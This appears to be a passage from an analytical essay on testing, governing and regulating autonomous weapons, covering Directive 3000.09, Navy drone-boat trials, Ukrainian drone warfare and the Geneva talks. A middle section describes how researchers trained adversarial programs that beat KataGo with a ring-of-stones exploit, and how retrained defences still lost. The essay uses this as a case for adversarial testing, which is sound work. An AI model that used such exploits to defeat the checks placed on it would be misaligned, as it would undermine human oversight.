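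Perrow's critics emphasise such cases. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. These included US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even a junior sailor can halt operations. Another example is SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme the US Navy set up after losing the Thresher in 1963. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Andrew Hopkins, another critic, objected that Perrow's two dimensions are too vague to test, so a defender can always say that a safe organisation has not yet had its accident.

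Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected to find high reliability but found a series of false warnings and near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better. Neither side has shown that accidents are inevitable or that good organisation can always prevent them. But carrier crews are reliable largely because many people are watching and have the authority to intervene. A weapon that operates for days without such people loses much of that protection, so the research on high reliability is less reassuring about autonomous weapons than about aircraft carriers.

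### What the Pentagon requires of tests

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" that may result from complex surroundings. It also requires weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Ilachinski gives four reasons, adapted from a Pentagon working group's report of 2015, why existing tests fall short of these demands:

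- An autonomous system can be in too many states for anyone to test them all.
- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, which multiply the number of cases.
- New behaviour can emerge that is in no specification, and existing tests are too coarse to deal with it.
- Performance depends partly on how far the operator trusts the machine, and a scripted test in a closed setting reveals little about that.

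If the patrol boat's situation is described by 50 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the radar works and whether another vessel is within a kilometre, there are 2^50 possible combinations, or about 10^15. Simulating them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. The real number of cases is larger still, because conditions come in degrees and the order in which they occur matters. Even for conventional systems, testing critical software costs seven times as much as developing it, according to an estimate in the January study.

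Weapons may still be able to meet the directive, because it tells developers to minimise dangerous failures rather than exclude every one. Nobody can list all unanticipated behaviour in advance, so the sensible reading is that testers must search for it seriously.

Ilachinski recommends new standards that draw on the accreditation practices of agent-based modellers. Yet the January study calls those practices "less than satisfactory, at best", because each developer tends to use a home-made method. The working group's proposals are more practical. It wanted testing to start with the first requirements and continue throughout development, and a simple monitor to restrain the system while it runs. Engineers could prove things about the monitor that they cannot prove about the network. The monitor could, for example, block the patrol boat's gun outside a marked area. This works well for rules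 about position or speed, but a rule against firing on fishing boats would still need something to recognise a fishing boat.

The Pentagon has since done some of what Ilachinski asked for. It issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on testing during development in February 2025. That May, however, Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the final tests of major weapons, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the cut would remove duplication, but it left fewer specialists to oversee testing, which autonomy makes harder.

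### Sampling, and an enemy who picks the sample

Testers do not need to try everything, which is a good answer to the 36-year figure. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommended simulating thousands of random but realistic scenarios, measuring performance statistically, and then using real trials to check the simulation at the extremes.

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, however many possible states there are. With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

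A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high, since a weapon that failed that often would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. To show a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. More seriously, test results apply only to conditions like those tested, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

The Go program KataGo had a weakness that thousands of successful trials against normal opponents would not have revealed. KataGo is freely available, plays far better than any human and has played tens of millions of games against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their improved version won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It induced KataGo to form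 a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In 2024 a team that included some of the same researchers tried three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its type of neural network. Each helped against the known attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of their games against the first defence, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third, mostly with variations on the ring.

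An enemy in wartime would seldom get the millions of practice games that these attackers had, and may not have a copy of the weapon's software. But captured machines would help the enemy, as would attacks that were developed on one network and also work on another. Testers should therefore hire their own attackers, and should not treat a repaired weakness as gone until a new attacker has tried and failed to exploit it.

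### Retesting a machine that learns

A sampling result also holds only if the system stays the same. If the patrol boat passes 3,000 trials in June and adjusts its network after every patrol in July, the June result no longer strictly applies in August. By then the boat may be better at finding smugglers but worse at recognising a fishing boat. Ilachinski therefore wants periodic recertification, at intervals that depend on what the machine has encountered, but he does not say how to calculate them.

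The Defense Science Board agreed that the Pentagon's methods were inadequate for software that learns, partly because the correct answer can change with experience. It suggested developing new methods on logistics software, where experts can easily judge a delivery plan. The Board also noted that people are learning systems, and that the way we come to trust them might be a starting point. Pilots, for example, have to pass regular checks. But unlike a pilot's bad habit, one boat's mistake could spread to the whole fleet if the boats share what they learn, as the Board also proposed.

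The simplest solution is to stop a weapon from learning in the field. Developers can collect its data, retrain the network ashore and release an updated version after testing, as they do with ordinary software. Directive 3000.09 already requires new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates. However, the weapon would adapt more slowly, and an enemy who changes tactics every week may outpace a monthly update.

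### Collisions in the 2025 trials

Autonomous boats have also surprised the Navy during tests. In July 2025, one stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat struck it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave at high speed and riding up, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing another autonomous vessel when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

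The fullest account is a Reuters investigation by David Jeans, which Dawn published in Pakistan as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels, but nobody has publicly established that this software was at fault.

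If the source is right, the accidents fit Perrow's idea of complex interactions, because products from different companies did not work together as expected. The accidents provide little evidence about unreadable networks. Two accidents also don't show that the boats are unusually unreliable, because trials are meant to find such faults before the boats carry weapons.

Most of the seven past failures in the January study did not involve machine learning either. At most three did: a research program that learned to claim credit for useful rules, Google's labelling of black people as gorillas, and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 began with conventional trading software whose sales set off further selling. According to the study, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes misidentified the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down in 1988. But the Navy's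 investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

Deep Blue, Ilachinski's chess example, surprised both its opponent and its makers even though programmers had written its rules by hand. He describes how it stunned Garry Kasparov by sacrificing a pawn, and adds that the move may have been due to a programming error. He apparently combined two incidents, as the pawn sacrifice came from their 1996 match and the suspected error produced a rook move in 1997.

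Ilachinski's conclusion that autonomous weapons will surprise their operators therefore doesn't depend on networks being unreadable. Unreadable networks matter more when engineers try to fix a fault. If two boats fail to exchange a message correctly, engineers can find the faulty code, correct it and repeat the test. They can also retrain a network that has learned the wrong thing, but KataGo's defenders did that repeatedly and new attackers still beat it.

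## How the fleet would use autonomous weapons, and under what limits

The fourth gap would remain even if engineers could build a perfectly reliable autonomous boat. Ilachinski argues that planners would still use it as if it had a crew. A crewed patrol boat returns to port when its sailors need sleep, keeps away from suspected mines and is too valuable to lose. If an autonomous boat simply takes over that patrol, it will do much the same work for somewhat longer. A plan written for an autonomous boat might instead leave it drifting silently off the harbour mouth for three weeks, or send it ahead of other ships to draw fire.

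Ilachinski wants the Pentagon to look for missions of this second kind, but he gives few examples apart from swarms. Plans written for crews can still suit machines, because machines also need fuel and repairs, and an uncrewed boat that sails with crewed ships has to behave in ways their crews can understand.

### New organisations in 2026

The Navy came close to admitting the problem in September 2026, when its senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, wrote that it had experimented with robotic systems for years but that much of the work had "advanced independently within individual domains" (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). He meant mainly the separation of air, surface and undersea forces, while Ilachinski was concerned with that of designers from planners. The Navy's new warfighting development centre should help with both, because it will develop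 concepts, train sailors and test equipment against realistic threats, including the loss of communications. It opened on 24 September with its command structure still unsettled, so there are no results to judge.

Two weeks later, a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) deployed with a sizeable unmanned surface vessel for the first time. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, called the vessel both "medium-sized" and "large-size", and that the Navy would not name the model. Cao said of its value, "Imagine having more guns out there." That sounds like a machine added to a plan for crewed ships, although the Navy may be keeping a more original concept secret. Cao also said that the Navy had used underwater vehicles to clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which is a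 better example of what Ilachinski wanted because the Navy can send a machine where it would not send people.

On 30 September, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

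Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". US Special Operations Command already has such powers and buys some of its own equipment. If the people who will use a drone also write its specification, they could close the fourth gap more directly than any study, but they could also open a new one between themselves and everyone else. Caudle warned that robotic warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community", which is a risk with a separate headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of the command. Whether expertise spreads will depend largely on whether those components work closely with ordinary units.

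### Swarms and large numbers of drones

In the January study, Ilachinski explains that each robot in a swarm relies on what it senses nearby and on messages from its neighbours. In the strict sense, he uses "swarm" only for groups of more than about ten. A simple way to test whether a group is a swarm is to remove one robot. The remaining robots in a swarm change what they do, while drones with separate pilots carry on as before unless their pilots intervene.

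The October report suggests three uses for swarms:

- As a massed munition, the drones divide the targets among themselves and attack together. If the enemy shoots one down, another can take over its target.
- As a self-healing surveillance network, they spread out over an area, and the neighbours of a lost drone move to cover the hole.
- As a distributed jammer, many small transmitters fly close to an enemy receiver. Jamming power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 1 km away needs only a hundredth of the power of one 10 km away.

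Simple swarms already existed. In October 2016, Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without a leader.

The war in Ukraine has so far shown the value of numbers more clearly than the value of swarming. Ukraine's government reported building more than two million drones in 2024. Many were first-person-view drones, which cost roughly $500 each and which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, so the attack was large and well coordinated but not a swarm.

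Ukrainian units have also used drones that coordinate more like a true swarm. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that software from the company Swarmer let drones decide when and in what order to strike after people had chosen the target area. One unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. These groups are smaller than Ilachinski's threshold for a swarm.

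Ilachinski recommends agent-based simulation for designing swarms and wargames for finding uses for them. He points out that modellers normally simplify a real system to understand it, but here designers can program the rules that work in a simulated swarm directly into the robots. For example, designers of the ten patrol boats that abandoned their harbour could limit the number that answer any one alarm, run the simulation thousands of times with different limits, and keep the limit that best balances help for a threatened boat against cover for the harbour. Officers could then play a wargame to see whether they trusted the boats and how an opponent would exploit the rule. Both methods depend on the accuracy of their assumptions about the enemy. Ukrainian units learn from combat, which is harsher but more reliable because they see within days which tactics fail.

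### Jamming and intrusion

Ilachinski argues that autonomy may reduce the harm from jamming, because a vehicle can continue its mission after losing contact with its operator. He adds that it may also make intrusion easier, since an enemy could take control of the vehicle, disrupt its behaviour or hide malicious software in it.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the first half of the claim. Drone pilots there often lose the video link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind an obstacle or comes within range of a jammer. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the target's image and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80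 per cent. Units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures are consistent with each other. If each drone has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, nine independent attempts have a 77 per cent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.85^9), about the same as one drone with a 75 per cent chance. In practice one jammer may stop all nine, so guidance can be even more valuable than this calculation implies.

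The size of the improvement is less certain, because the figures don't come from a controlled trial. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. That implies a success rate without guidance of perhaps 20–40 per cent, twice Bondar's figure. They also found that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy the vehicle. Both sides can also avoid jamming without autonomy, by controlling the drone through a thin optical fibre that it unwinds as it flies.

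The evidence for the second half of the claim is weaker. Ilachinski cites two incidents from 2011. In one, a keystroke-logging virus infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews controlled drones. This was a weakness of remote control, not autonomy. In the other, Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone. An Iranian engineer later claimed that his side had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while trying to return to base. US officials blamed a malfunction. If the engineer's account is true, it supports Ilachinski's claim well, because Iran exploited the drone's automatic response to losing contact.

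Terminal guidance similarly shifts the defender's target from the radio link to the camera. Jamming the link no longer helps much, so the defender tries to deceive the camera with smoke, camouflage or decoys. Swarms depend less on a link to an operator but more on links among their drones, and an enemy who jams those links may stop the drones from coordinating.

### Many cheap machines or a few complex ones

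Ilachinski asks whether the Pentagon should buy large numbers of simple, disposable vehicles or small numbers of complex ones, but does not answer. In the January study, he quotes Martin Libicki of the National Defense University, who predicted in 1995 that large, complex platforms would eventually give way to "the small and the many", though at different times in different kinds of warfare. Ilachinski cautions that a swarm of simple robots may not cost less than one capable robot once the buyer counts training, maintenance and operators.

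The hit rates from Ukraine allow a rough calculation of what guidance is worth. A $500 drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. If guidance raises the rate to 75 per cent, the drone can cost up to $2,500 before the cost per hit rises, so the guidance is worth up to $2,000 per drone. If the rate without guidance was already 30 per cent, it is worth only $750. Even a cheap weapon can therefore justify some complexity, but how much depends on the hit rate without guidance, which nobody knows well. The calculation leaves out pilots' time, which would make guidance more valuable.

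The mission of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on an attack or a defence than the enemy must spend in response. The Navy was losing that exchange in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, when its ships fired missiles costing around $2 million each at far cheaper Houthi drones.

The lesson from Ukraine doesn't apply directly to the Pacific, because a drone with a range of 20 km is useful on a land front but cannot cross an ocean. The unmanned vessels that the Navy ordered in September, which are cheap by its current standards, cost about $40 million each on average. A destroyer costs roughly 60 times as much but does many things that these vessels cannot.

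### What Directive 3000.09 permits

In a footnote to the October report, Ilachinski writes that Directive 3000.09 "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons. This is wrong. In the January study, he also first says that the directive prohibits such weapons, but he then quotes the clause that allows exceptions and correctly concludes that their development is "not strictly forbidden".

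The 2012 directive approves some uses in advance. It allows semi-autonomous weapons, but they may not choose new targets if they lose contact with their operators. A drone with terminal guidance meets this condition as long as it pursues only the target its pilot marked. Supervised autonomous weapons may defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but may not select people as targets. Fully autonomous weapons may use non-lethal means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

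Three senior officials must approve any other weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A commander may exercise this judgement in deciding where and when to release the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

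The 2023 revision kept this structure but added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews. It also extended the advance approval to supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The patrol boat could therefore shoot down an incoming drone without a special review if an operator was watching, but it would need a review before it could select and attack crewed boats by itself.

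The policy was still in dispute in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed updating because people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. In the same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the panel had taken a first step towards putting limits into law. Pentagon officials correctly told Anthropic that existing policy already limited fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can lift that limit by itself.

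### Civilians and the case for robots

Any weapon must also comply with the law of war, and Ilachinski concentrates on the principle of distinction, which requires forces to attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". (Ilachinski cites Article 52(1) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the test is in Article 52(2).)

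The last condition is the hardest for a machine. A fishing boat is normally civilian, but becomes a military objective while its crew is laying mines. A network could recognise fishing boats perfectly and still fail to distinguish a civilian one from a military objective. In 2017 Ilachinski judged the necessary reasoning to be beyond the state of the art. Current AI models can describe a scene and discuss its legal significance, but the answer may depend on facts that aren't visible in the scene, such as what the boat did the night before.

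The Pentagon's legal manual places the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants on people, not on weapons. A commander could therefore comply by releasing an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians, for example against submarines in a closed area. This is much easier at sea than in a city, and it works only as long as civilians stay away.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the best-known case for autonomous weapons. He argues that they don't have to be perfect, only better than soldiers, just as a driverless car is worth having if it crashes less often than human drivers. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it can wait longer before firing because it doesn't need to protect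 itself.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack in two steps. It first blocks any attack that would break the law or the rules of engagement, and permits others only if orders require them. It then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target. Arkin admits that it is too early to know whether this would work. The governor depends on a solution to the problem of distinction, because its first step requires the robot to tell combatants from civilians.

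Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, objects that a robot with ethical rules "won't really care" and will only follow its designer's idea of ethics. This is true, but the objection is weaker than it sounds, because armies also give soldiers rules that other people wrote, and civilians have more reason to care whether a weapon spares them than whether it cares about them. Sharkey has elsewhere made the more practical objection that nobody can give a computer a usable definition of a civilian.

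Another weakness in Arkin's comparison is that the operator of a remotely piloted drone is also out of danger and has no need to fire in self-defence. Much of the benefit Arkin expects therefore comes from removing people from the battlefield, which remote control does without handing the decision to kill to a machine. Autonomous weapons would have to do better than remotely piloted ones, and there is no good public evidence on whether they would.

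A ban could be justified even if Arkin were right about individual robots. In 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for any significant military power to mass-produce. They were concerned about an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war, and better target recognition would not prevent either.

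### The Geneva talks, 2017 to 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Ilachinski noted that a group of government experts would meet in 2017 and might lay the groundwork for a ban. The group's first session that year was cancelled for lack of money, and it met in November. By 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The principles are not binding, and in 2021 the members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

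The main obstacle is that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But such resolutions are not binding, and the United States, which supported the 2024 resolution, voted against its successor in 2025.

In November 2026 the members agreed to draw up possible rules by 2028, without deciding whether these would be binding. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning. The positions were:

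- Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.
- The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.
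- China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. But it defines them so narrowly, as machines that nobody can switch off, for example, that a ban on those terms would cover almost nothing.

The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while campaigners complained that it gave the technology two more years to develop faster than diplomats could agree on rules. Activists quoted by ABC News said that drones that can strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used, so there may still be time for rules to affect what armies buy.

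Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners won treaties this way against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and many countries destroyed their stocks as a result. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.
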